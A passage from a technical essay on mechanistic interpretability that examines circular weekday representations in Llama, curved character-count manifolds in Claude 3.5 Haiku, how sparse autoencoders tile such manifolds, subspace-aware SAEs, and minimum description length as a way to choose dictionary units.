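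They also measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. The Jacobian matrix gives this effect for every pair of entries, and they summarised it as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Earlier research had found that models are less sensitive around activations that occur in ordinary use. On a map of the plane around the circle, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday, which extended outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel.

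The strength of this pattern varies by model and by the direction of movement. Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive to small movements along the circle between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 for Mistral 7B and only 1.3 for GPT-2 XL. When the measure covers movements in all directions, the ratios fall to 1.12 for Llama, 1.30 for Mistral 7B and 1.01 for GPT-2 XL. These results are strong evidence of steps along the circle in Llama and Mistral 7B, but they show little sign of spokes in GPT-2 XL.

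If the circle were continuous, some inputs should fall between the weekdays. Times of day are the obvious inputs to test, since 11 p.m. on Monday is almost Tuesday. Neighbouring days in Llama are 44 to 60 degrees apart, so a full day would span that angle, but clock times moved the weekdays by at most 6.3 degrees. Nearly all of the variation with clock time was along an axis at 88 degrees to the weekday plane.

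Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the model uses position on the circle to represent the time of day. They took unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for Wednesday along the circle, up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. If the angle represented time, the prediction should have shifted by up to twelve hours. It shifted by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation equally far along a direction off the circle that separates "late" from "early" shifted the prediction by 1.1 hours one way and 1.8 the other. So Llama represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

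Uncertainty could also fill the gaps between days, if a sentence that favours Monday and Tuesday equally landed between them. The main prompts were sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more evenly matched, the activation stayed near the spoke of one day and moved towards the centre of the circle. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" arguably describes a varying schedule rather than uncertainty, but prompts with stated odds and percentages gave the same pattern. For neighbouring days, the two groups of activations were too close to separate cleanly, so the evidence comes mainly from days further apart.

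In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were scattered so widely that they seemed to fill the gaps between weekdays. Gupta and colleagues made seven versions of each excerpt that differed only in the final weekday, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating them around the circle.

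The sensitivity results are the less secure part of the argument. Gupta and colleagues say it isn't yet clear what causes regions of low sensitivity or whether they reliably mark activations that occur in ordinary use. Much of the pattern comes from changes in the scores for the weekday names, although a weaker version remains without them. A different curve between the days might also have given different results. The tests with clock times, uncertainty and web text don't depend on sensitivity, and all three leave the gaps mostly empty. These tests suggest that the two most plausible concepts don't belong in the gaps, but they can't rule out an untested one.

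### A curve that a model does compute with

For a different task, there is good evidence that a model uses the shape of a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. In one prompt, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50, so "tin" would fit but "aluminum" would not. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to count the characters in the line, infer the limit from earlier lines and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

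Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A linear probe could also predict the count with an R² of 0.985. Someone who saw only the probe result might have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

The model compares the count with the line width in its attention heads, which use dot products to decide which earlier tokens to take information from. A simplified version with a flat circle shows why a curve helps. Place a count of i characters at the angle c·i and a line width of w at the angle c·w, where c is small enough that the numbers don't go all the way round. If the head turns the count forward by c·r, the dot product becomes

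cos(c · (w − i − r)),

which is largest when exactly r characters remain, whatever the width. If the count and the width were each stored along a single line, the dot product would be proportional to i·w. That keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the end of the line.

The weights of the actual heads do something similar. Before a head acts, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The head's weights rotate the two curves so that the similarity rises to nearly 1 where the count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes 5 remaining characters from 17, which one head alone would confuse. In later layers, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

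Interventions support this account. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace made predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within it changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to find inputs that should disrupt it. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which appears in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction, although most other pairs of characters had only moderate effects.

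The evidence that the model computes with the geometry is stronger here than for weekdays, because the weights act on the whole curve and the same rotation works for any line width. The study leaves parts of the task unexplained, such as how the model handles uncertain counts and how it works out the width when earlier lines differ in length.

A dictionary can describe the same computation with separate latents. Ten latents track the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and together they reconstruct the curve closely. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two views of the same object. They found the curve only through the latents, after an attempt with probes alone had gone poorly. But they think the latents break the computation into many pieces and make it needlessly complicated. Describing a head's single rotation of a curve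 in terms of latents takes a table of interactions between every count and every width.

### Does each day deserve its own atom?

The spokes strengthen the case for a dictionary with one atom per day. If the model has seven states, the weekday directions are special, whereas on a continuous ring any seven evenly spaced directions would work equally well and choosing the weekdays would be a convention. Distance along a spoke also seems to track how strongly the text indicates that day, as the strength of an ordinary one-directional feature should.

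Such a list also omits calendar order, but this matters less than it first seemed, because Llama apparently gets the order for arithmetic by converting each day to a number. It could do this from seven separate states without using their positions on the circle.

The seven atoms would still share a plane. Directions 44 to 60 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.50, so they are far from perpendicular. The closest pair would pass the 0.7 threshold that studies comparing different seeds use to count two atoms as the same feature. One atom per day or month would also describe only some tokens well. Twelve atoms might be a good description at the word "August", but at the last token of the question, layer 18 represents the number 14 on several circles.

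Weekdays may also be a poor guide to continuous concepts. There are only seven, each has its own name, and text rarely refers to anything between Monday and Tuesday. Character counts are whole numbers too, but there are 150 of them on one curve, and probes for the count are typically off by about five characters, so there are no clear gaps between neighbouring counts.

Wurgaft and colleagues also studied a concept that really is continuous, the position of a car in a valley, using a small network trained to predict video frames. Steering in a straight line between two positions produced a blurred car, while steering along the fitted curve moved the car smoothly through the positions in between. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and the output curve, but they calculated the output probabilities for position from the same activations, so the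 video frames are better evidence that points in the gaps can stand for real values.

Colour would be a useful test for language models, because it varies continuously in the world but text divides it into named categories. Gupta and colleagues leave this test for future work. If sensitivity had minima at "red" and "orange" and none between them, that would suggest that names create discrete states even for a continuous concept. If sensitivity were even and descriptions such as "reddish orange" fell between the two, one atom per named colour would be much harder to justify than one atom per day.

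## What does a sparse dictionary learn when a feature is a curve or surface?

Suppose a feature's activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. A dictionary has m evenly spaced atoms in the same plane, and only one of them may be active at a time. Each atom then covers an arc that extends by an angle of π/m to either side. For an activation at angle θ from its atom, the best strength is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin² θ. The average over the arc is

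½ · (1 − sin(2π/m) / (2π/m)).

The error is 6.4% of the activations' squared length with 7 atoms, 2.3% with 12 and 0.6% with 24. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so adding atoms always reduces it, even though the circle occupies only two dimensions. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold, and they call covering it with many atoms tiling.

The error depends only on the spacing of the atoms, so rotating them all together by any angle leaves it unchanged. Infinitely many dictionaries are therefore equally good. Two training runs could both reach the minimum error with different atoms, and better optimization would not make them agree.

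If two atoms may be active at once, three atoms are enough to represent every point in the plane. Placed 120 degrees apart, they divide the plane into three wedges, and every point in a wedge is a sum of the two atoms at its edges with nonnegative strengths. This works at any rotation, so the dictionary is still not unique. A fourth atom doesn't improve reconstruction in a TopK SAE with two active latents, but it can reduce the penalty in an SAE with an L1 penalty. A unit vector halfway between two of the three atoms needs both at strength 1, for a total of 2, whereas an atom pointing in the same direction would need a strength of only 1.

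| Atoms on the circle | Squared error, one active atom | Average total strength, two active atoms and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 1.65 |
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 7 | 6.4% | 1.07 |
| 12 | 2.3% | 1.02 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.01 |

The result is different if the data are seven discrete points on the circle, as the weekdays in Llama seem to be. A dictionary of seven atoms, used one at a time, can reconstruct these points exactly only if each atom aligns with a different point, so the dictionary is unique. Rotating it by 10 degrees would cause an error of 3%. But uniqueness also depends on the number of atoms. With six, two neighbouring points must share an atom, and all seven neighbouring pairs are equally good choices.

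### Capture, shattering and dilution

Because real activations contain many features at once, Bhalla and colleagues ask what an SAE does with a sum of points from several manifolds. They distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on the manifold. The group can have at most as many atoms as there are dimensions in the smallest flat space containing the manifold, which is two for a circle. In shattering, each atom covers a different stretch of the manifold, and the atoms rarely fire together. In dilution, several overlapping atoms fire at each point, and the set of active atoms changes gradually along the manifold, but no group small enough to count as capture can reconstruct the whole manifold.

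They prove that a dictionary captures a manifold in k dimensions if it contains k atoms that span those dimensions, its reconstruction is accurate, and its coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, the limit is 1/3. Any three atoms in a plane include two with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5, so the coherence condition rules out a third atom in the circle's plane. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why training would avoid tiling. It also assumes that a separate search method, orthogonal matching pursuit, computes the codes and can use negative strengths. An ordinary SAE would need two opposite atoms for each axis, which would raise the coherence to 1.

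To see what SAEs learn in training, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark of 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, with six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each artificial activation is the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such activations, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they kept only as many atoms as the manifold has dimensions and calculated how much of its variance those atoms reconstructed.

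With very few active latents, unrelated manifolds shared atoms and each manifold was shattered, while with many active latents, redundant atoms fired at every point (dilution). Capture scores were highest at about four active latents. This is surprisingly low, because four of these manifolds together occupy ten or eleven dimensions on average, so capturing them fully should take about that many active latents. The groups of atoms were clearest in the firing statistics at 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to the expected number. The benchmark is also fairly easy, because all 48 manifolds together need about 126 dimensions, just under the 128 available, whereas superposition in a language model would involve far more features than dimensions.

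### Five types of SAE on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They compared L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They tested them on nine concepts, including age, temperature, colour, weekday, year and the formality of a text.

On average, the SAEs did not capture these manifolds compactly. The variance explained kept rising as atoms were added, well past the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. Individual latents reconstructed overlapping local patches. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the SAEs are in the dilution regime.

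The latents for years show that a tiling need not be arbitrary. In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the last digit of the year, firing once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Ten latents for the digit and 20 for the decade could identify 200 years. This division follows the way people write years, and SAEs trained with several different methods learned it. Concepts that people write with digits or names often have natural places to divide them, unlike a uniform circle.

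### Finding the group that belongs together

If the meaningful unit is a group of atoms, researchers need a way to find the group without knowing the concept in advance. Engels and colleagues clustered atoms by cosine similarity. This can fail because two atoms that span a plane may be perpendicular, and atoms on opposite sides of a tiled circle point in opposite directions.

Bhalla and colleagues use the firing pattern instead. They set s_i to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

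p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i).

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number h_i accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. For example, latents for "oven" and "teaspoon" may often fire together only because both words appear in recipes. If a recipe latent explains the link, their coupling is close to zero.

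Capture should produce mostly positive couplings within a group, shattering mostly negative ones, and dilution a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by the size of their couplings, regardless of sign. On a BatchTopK SAE, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group they hadn't looked for, which seems to represent the degree of uncertainty or measurement error in scientific text.

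There is little evidence that grouping latents by their Ising couplings works better than other methods. The comparison covered only three concepts, with three latents for each. Cosine similarity did not separate the concepts well. Ising couplings did, but so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct.

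### Does tiling explain why seeds disagree?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that it can, since many sets of axes or tilings describe the same manifold equally well.

They tested this by comparing SAEs of different types, not by retraining one SAE with new seeds. They used optimal transport to match the features of one SAE to those of another with the smallest total mismatch. The atoms matched poorly, as did the codes on ordinary text, but the codes for points on a particular manifold matched well. This fits their explanation, but the test is easy to pass. They point out that any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve the manifold's shape somehow, so good SAEs should agree on the shape even if tiling did not contribute to the differences between their atoms.

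The circle also shows a limit to the explanation. Seven evenly spaced atoms are 51 degrees apart, so after any rotation each one is within 26 degrees of an atom in the original dictionary. Studies that compare seeds usually count atoms as matched if they are within about 46 degrees of each other, so they would count all seven as matched.

Tiling, like rotated axes, can leave many latents unmatched only if the features span many dimensions and have relatively few atoms each. The representation of the months bends through several dimensions, but nobody has counted how many latents belong to such features.

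Results by Peng and colleagues suggest that much of a dictionary is not arbitrary in this way. They trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that any two shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal components usually had no matches, and never more than 15% matched. The best tiling of a curve puts more atoms where the data are denser, so its atoms should shift when the text changes, though a loose matching rule might miss small shifts. These SAEs also used text embeddings rather than the token activations that Bhalla and colleagues studied.

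The uniqueness theorem from the same work doesn't apply here, because its assumptions exclude tiled manifolds. It requires small sets of atoms to be clearly linearly independent, which three atoms in a plane cannot be. It also requires every combination of atoms to occur, including combinations with one axis of a plane but not the other, but on a circle one coordinate is zero at only four points.

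### When common manifolds crowd out rare features

Tiling also uses up latents that could represent something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out when this becomes a serious problem. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then

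p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …,

where p_i is how often feature i occurs, n_i is the number of latents assigned to it, and L_i is the loss on that feature. Training has to divide N latents among the features.

When a feature is a curve or surface, the second, tenth and hundredth latents used for it may all reduce the loss a little further. If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, one latent per feature removes all the avoidable loss. The best dictionary of N latents then contains the N most common features, and doubling its size doubles the number of features found.

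To compare these gains, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α) and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β. A large α means that frequencies drop quickly, and a small β means that tiling keeps helping for a long time. At the optimum, moving a latent from one feature to another must not reduce the loss, so p_i · n_i^−(1+β) must be the same for every feature. This gives

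n_i ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β).

If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents as the dictionary grows, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single common manifold took up almost all the other latents.

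A circle is probably too simple to have this effect. In the calculation at the start of this section, the error fell roughly as 1/m², so β is 2. On a surface with D dimensions, the distance between neighbouring atoms shrinks only as n^(−1/D) and the squared error as n^(−2/D), so β is 2/D. If α is 0.5, crowding out would begin when D is greater than 4. Michaud and colleagues found very slow improvement on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, with β around 0.05. Their loss included an L1 penalty that tiling can't remove entirely, so its curve is flatter than that of the reconstruction error alone.

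Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime, and their measurements don't settle it. They measured how quickly the firing frequencies of latents fall in two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α between about 0.5 and 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so these measurements would imply a negative α, which would put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Latent frequencies are also a poor guide to feature frequencies if tiling splits features among many latents.

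They also looked for signs of dense tiling in SAEs for Gemma. In some of these SAEs, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in one SAE they examined more closely, the neighbours never fired. This is evidence against huge numbers of atoms tiling a manifold. The 0.97 threshold would miss sparser tiling, though, since 12 atoms evenly spaced on a circle have a similarity of only 0.87 to their nearest neighbours.

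Their best evidence against crowding out comes from features whose strength varies. When the artificial data filled a thick shell instead of a thin sphere, the loss stopped improving at about 2d latents for a feature in d dimensions, which is enough for one latent for each direction along each axis. The cone of weekdays in GPT-2 suggests that real features also vary in strength.

A likely reason is that the encoder has a fixed threshold. Suppose a latent fires when the projection onto its direction exceeds 0.9. At distance 1 from the origin it fires within 26 degrees of its direction, which suits a tiling with seven atoms. At distance 2 it fires within 63 degrees, and at distance 0.5 it never fires, so the arc it covers depends on the activation's strength. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which both work this way. A TopK SAE keeps the latents with the largest values,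 so if the encoder has no offsets, making an activation stronger doesn't change which latents it keeps. Bhalla and colleagues found that TopK SAEs did divide the space around the weekdays by angle. The reassuring result may therefore not apply to TopK SAEs.

### Making the subspace the unit

A different response is to give each unit of the dictionary several dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, start by proving that ordinary SAEs have reasons to split such features. Suppose a feature fills part of a sphere in d dimensions and an SAE can use only k atoms for it at a time, with k smaller than d. To keep the error below ε, the number of atoms must grow at least as fast as

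(1/ε)^((d − k)/k).

If only one atom can be active at a time, halving the error on a circle takes at least about twice as many atoms. For a sphere in six-dimensional space, it takes about 32 times as many. If six atoms can be active at once and their strengths can be negative, six perpendicular atoms reconstruct every point on that sphere exactly.

They also show that an L1 penalty favours extra atoms even when a full set of axes is available. Adding any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the average loss, for the same reason that a "blue square" atom does. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs. In an experiment on artificial data, a TopK SAE with 64 active latents used about two atoms per dimension, which is where the ReLU SAEs had also levelled off. With only 32 active latents, it used about 647 atoms for features with 16 dimensions and reconstructed them badly.

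The subspace-aware SAE (SASA) organizes its latents into groups of r. For each group, the encoder computes a vector a_k = E_k x. SASA keeps the s groups whose vectors have the largest norms and sets the others to zero. The decoder then sums D_k a_k over the active groups. The sparsity limit applies to the number of groups, so a group that uses all r of its latents counts the same as a group that uses one. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the singular values of each product D_k E_k, which discourages dimensions that barely reduce the error.

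This design leaves the axes within a group arbitrary. For any rotation Q, replacing a_k by Qa_k and D_k by D_kQᵀ changes neither the reconstruction nor the length of a_k, so the same groups are selected. Only the subspace can be unique. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that it is unique in a simple case, where one feature fills a sphere evenly and only one group can be active. For a suitable penalty, every optimal solution then uses a single group that spans exactly the feature's subspace. They do not prove this for activations that combine several features.

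The GPT-2 experiment compared SASA with ordinary SAEs that had the same number of atoms. SASA had 4,096 groups of six atoms, with 20 groups active at once.

| | BatchTopK SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption | 25% | 11% |
| Absorption for concept families such as weekdays | 55% | 24% |
| Accuracy in telling family members apart | 69% | 86% |
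| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 88% | 83% |

SASA's lower absorption is encouraging but depends on the settings. With half as many active latents, BatchTopK had slightly less first-letter absorption than SASA. Matryoshka SAEs had more absorption than either method in the main comparison, although their developers had found that they nearly eliminated it.

The design of the test for telling members of a family apart favours SASA, because a latent or group was included only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples. A dictionary with one latent for each weekday would identify the day perfectly, but each latent would fire on only about a seventh of the examples, so the test would exclude them all. The result shows that a SASA group for weekdays contains information about which day it is, but it doesn't show that an ordinary dictionary lacks that information.

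In Mistral 7B, one group of eight dimensions contained all twelve months in a ring, in calendar order. Adding this group's direction to an activation raised the probability of a month name from 5.6% to 79%, while directions from other groups raised it to at most 8.3%. On prompts that called for a month, removing the group's subspace lowered the probability from 86% to 41%. The model clearly uses this subspace, but the remaining 41% suggests that some information about the month lies outside it.

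### Is the group canonical?

Dalili and Mahdavi report most of their GPT-2 scores as averages over three seeds, with the spread. Similar scores wouldn't show that separate training runs find the same groups. One could test that by matching groups between runs by how much of one subspace lies inside the other. Two random six-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768 dimensions overlap by only 0.8% on average, so real matches should be easy to recognize. Gerasimov and colleagues found a region shared by unstable latents, but it has hundreds of dimensions, so it can't replace this test.

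Some groups might not return. Features that always occur together can share a group or have separate ones, just as a vector can be moved between colour and shape when every object has both. The group version of the coherence guarantee is also too weak for the SAEs people train. It covers fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active groups, where μ is the largest cosine similarity between directions in two different groups. In a GPT-2 model with ten active groups, Dalili and Mahdavi found that this maximum had a median of 0.131 across pairs of the 500 most active groups. Even if no pair exceeded that median, the guarantee would cover at most four active groups.

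The groups don't always correspond to single concepts either. One six-dimensional group in GPT-2 represents days, months, years and seasons in different regions of the same space. This could be a single "calendar" unit, or the width of six could have forced several manifolds together. Training with wider or narrower groups might divide them differently.

Researchers choose that width, and the best choice depends on the concept. In a smaller GPT-2 dictionary with 30 active latents, reducing the width from six to two lowered first-letter absorption from 15% to 8% but raised it for concept families from 8% to 19%. The penalty on singular values only partly adjusts the number of dimensions. On artificial data with groups of ten, it reduced the effective number of dimensions for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far from one.

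Even if the penalty worked perfectly, its weight λ would determine how many dimensions are kept. For a single group, the best solution drops any direction whose variance, averaged over all tokens, is at most λ/2. In the example where the co-occurrence of months halves with each month of separation, the two yearly waves each account for 22% of the variation, the next two for 11% each and the next two for about 7% each. If the total variance is 1, λ = 0.3 keeps two dimensions, λ = 0.16 keeps four and λ = 0.1 keeps six. If months appeared half as often in the training text, λ = 0.16 would keep only two.

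The number of dimensions in a group can therefore change with the training text even if the language model stays the same. A sharp drop in variance after the second or fourth dimension would make the choice less arbitrary, because a wide range of penalties would give the same number of dimensions. The months in this example show no such drop, but testing which dimensions later layers use could help settle where their subspace ends.

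## What does a compression objective converge to if no dictionary is unique?

A researcher could choose between seven weekday atoms and a two-dimensional group by counting the bits each needs to describe the activations and keeping the one that needs fewer. Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle. Ramirez and Sapiro applied it to dictionary learning in 2012, and *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applied it to SAEs. If it worked, researchers could choose width, sparsity and group size together by minimizing description length.

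### Counting the bits

Suppose one person wants to send a model's activations to another. The sender transmits the dictionary once, then a code for each activation, and then whatever the reconstruction missed. The description length is the total:

bits for the dictionary + bits for the codes + bits for the remaining error.

Statisticians call this a two-part code, because the dictionary comes first and everything specific to an activation comes second. Ayonrinde and colleagues simplify it. They fix a tolerance for the error and compare only SAEs that meet it, and they set the dictionary aside because its cost doesn't grow with the number of tokens. That leaves the codes. If k of m latents are active and each strength takes b bits, the code for one activation takes at most about

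k · (b + log₂ m)

bits, since it takes log₂ m bits to name one latent out of m.

One public SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which about 65 are active per token. At 7 bits per strength, its codes take 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have one atom for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have mistakenly multiplied the 1,999 bits needed to name the atom by the 7 bits for its strength. The formula adds them, which gives 2,006 bits, so the ordinary SAE still has the shortest codes of the three.

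The comparison is biased toward the SAE, as Ayonrinde and colleagues note, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance while the other two descriptions are exact. Describing the missing 7% could take many more bits. If the error looks like random noise spread evenly over all dimensions, cutting its variance to a quarter takes one more bit per dimension, or 768 bits per token. The dictionary adds far fewer. At 16 bits per entry it takes 307 million bits, or about 0.3 bits per token over a billion tokens.

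### What the SAE loss leaves out

The usual SAE loss is a rough version of this sum. An efficient code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a value with probability p. If the error in each dimension follows a normal distribution with variance σ², an error of ‖x − x̂‖² takes ‖x − x̂‖² / (2σ² ln 2) bits plus a constant. If a latent's strength f follows an exponential distribution with density a · e^(−af), it takes af / ln 2 bits plus a constant. Adding these up and multiplying by 2σ² ln 2 gives

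‖x − x̂‖² + 2σ²a · (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m) + constant,

which is the L1 loss with λ = 2σ²a.

The constant grows with the number of latents, so the loss is a poor way to compare dictionaries of different sizes. The loss also has no term for the dictionary itself. And the exponential distribution fits badly, because most latents are exactly zero on nearly every token. For such latents, much of the information lies in which ones are active. Recording whether a latent is active takes

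H(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits per token if it is active on a fraction p of tokens. The L1 penalty ignores this cost, and so does the TopK loss, which contains only the error.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs with many widths and sparsities on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They did not train on the full description length either. Instead, they took the SAEs with the same reconstruction error, rounded the strengths to about 5 bits, and calculated how many bits the codes took. In the SAE with the shortest codes, the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. In wider and sparser SAEs they looked like whole digits, and in denser ones like small fragments.

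This partly answers Leo Gao's point about an SAE with one atom for each data point. Such a dictionary has long codes, so minimizing description length limits how large the dictionary grows. However, the evidence comes from one small set of images, and the conclusion that strokes are the right parts is based on how they look.

### The answer depends on the code

Description length also gives a rule for when a combination of features should get its own latent. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, always at the same strength. An SAE can have one latent for each feature, or three latents that never fire together, for A alone, B alone and both. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the bits each option needs to record which latents are active. The table shows this comparison for two cases.

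| Tokens with both A and B | Bits per token, two latents | Bits per token, three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent features) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The dictionary with three latents always has fewer active on average, so sparsity favours it in both rows, but description length favours it only when A and B occur together often enough.

However, these figures assume a separate code for each latent. Which latents are active in the two-atom dictionary determines which are active in the three-atom one, and vice versa. A code that made full use of the correlations would therefore take the same number of bits for both dictionaries, 0.938 in the first row and 0.848 in the second. The objective would then always favor the two-atom dictionary, because it has one fewer atom.

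The same thing happens with absorption. In the earlier example, "starts with S" applies to 10% of tokens and "short" to 3%. With a separate code for each latent, the true dictionary takes 0.663 bits per token and the absorbed one takes 0.560, so minimizing description length selects the wrong dictionary, just as maximizing sparsity does. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a code arranged as a tree, which first records whether the word starts with S and, only if it does, whether it is "short". That takes 0.557 bits. The tree code is always shorter than the absorbed version, but here the difference that decides the choice of units is only 0.003 bits per token.

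Ayonrinde and colleagues code latents separately because people can't keep track of every combination of thousands of latents. An explanation therefore has to let people understand each latent, or at most each small tree of latents, on its own. This requirement is sensible for an explanation, but it comes from the needs of human readers, and a model that doesn't have to meet it may have other units.

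### Convergence in value and in solution

At a fixed precision, a shortest description always exists, because there are only finitely many bit strings up to any given length. But several descriptions may tie for shortest, so the training loss can approach its minimum without the dictionary approaching a particular set of atoms. This may be one reason Liu's SAEs stopped improving their reconstruction long before their atoms settled.

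Some ties are harmless, such as those between dictionaries that differ only in the order of their atoms. A file that lists the 25,000 atoms of the GPT-2 dictionary in a particular order uses about 329,000 bits to encode that order, and those bits carry no information about the model. The bits that fix the angle of a rotated tiling also carry no information about the model, but the choice of angle matters because a researcher would describe the rotated atoms differently and might report them as different features.

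Exact ties are probably rare in real text, because small irregularities in word frequencies make the description slightly shorter at one angle. The shortest description could then be unique for a given body of text but depend on details that have little to do with the model. With a slightly different mix of documents, the shortest description would use other atoms and have almost the same length.

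A famous theorem about description lengths doesn't help here. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. It depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

This is the invariance theorem. It holds because putting an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of the shortest program for x in V gives a program for x in U, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on x.

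The theorem limits how much the lengths of the shortest programs in two languages can differ, but those programs may have no parts in common, and several programs can tie for shortest. The constant can also be larger than the differences that matter for choosing features. For example, a 50-kilobyte interpreter makes it 400,000 bits. The theorem also doesn't cover SAEs, because a dictionary with a fixed code is not a general-purpose language. The gap between separate and joint codes in the table is a fixed number of bits per token, so it grows without limit as the text gets longer.

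### Seven atoms or one plane

The weekdays show how the preferred units can change while the model stays the same. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and the seven days lie on seven spokes in a plane, at varying distances from the centre. A dictionary can represent them with seven atoms, one per day, and one coefficient per token, or with a single two-dimensional block, which needs two dictionary vectors and two coefficients per token. Both reconstruct the activations equally well. Assume for now that naming an atom takes as many bits as naming the block.

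At 16 bits per entry, a vector takes 4,096 · 16 = 65,536 bits. The seven atoms need five more vectors than the block, or 327,680 extra bits. At 8 bits per coefficient, they save 8 bits on every weekday token. They repay their cost after

327,680 / 8 = 40,960

weekday tokens. With less text than that, the plane is the shorter description, and with more text, the seven atoms are.

| Change to the example | Weekday tokens needed to repay the atoms |
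|---|---|
| None | 40,960 |
| 8 bits per dictionary entry | 20,480 |
| 4 bits per coefficient | 81,920 |
| 768 dimensions | 7,680 |
| Naming one day out of seven takes 2.8 bits more than naming the block | about 63,100 |

The type of text matters just as much. If one token in 1,000 is a weekday, seven atoms give a shorter total description than a plane once there are more than 41 million tokens. In computer code with one weekday per 100,000 tokens, that takes 4.1 billion. An SAE trained on 500 million tokens should therefore have seven atoms for the first text and a plane for the code. Months need ten extra vectors instead of five, so their atoms shorten the description only after 81,920 month tokens. With 60,000 weekday tokens and 60,000 month tokens, the shortest description would use atoms for days and a plane for months, even if the model treated both the same way.

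Another code beats both the block and the atoms at any sample size. The sender transmits the two vectors of the plane and a list of seven angles, which take 8 bits each, or 56 bits in total. Each token then needs 8 bits for the strength and 2.8 bits for the day. The dictionary is nearly as small as the block's, and the token codes are as short as the atoms'. This code describes a plane with seven marked directions, which is also what Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggest for Llama. But it was easy to design only because those experiments had already revealed the structure.

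### What the best dictionaries might have in common

If many dictionaries achieve the same or nearly the same value of the compression objective, a trained SAE can still provide reliable information about the model. The amount of reliable information depends on what those dictionaries have in common.

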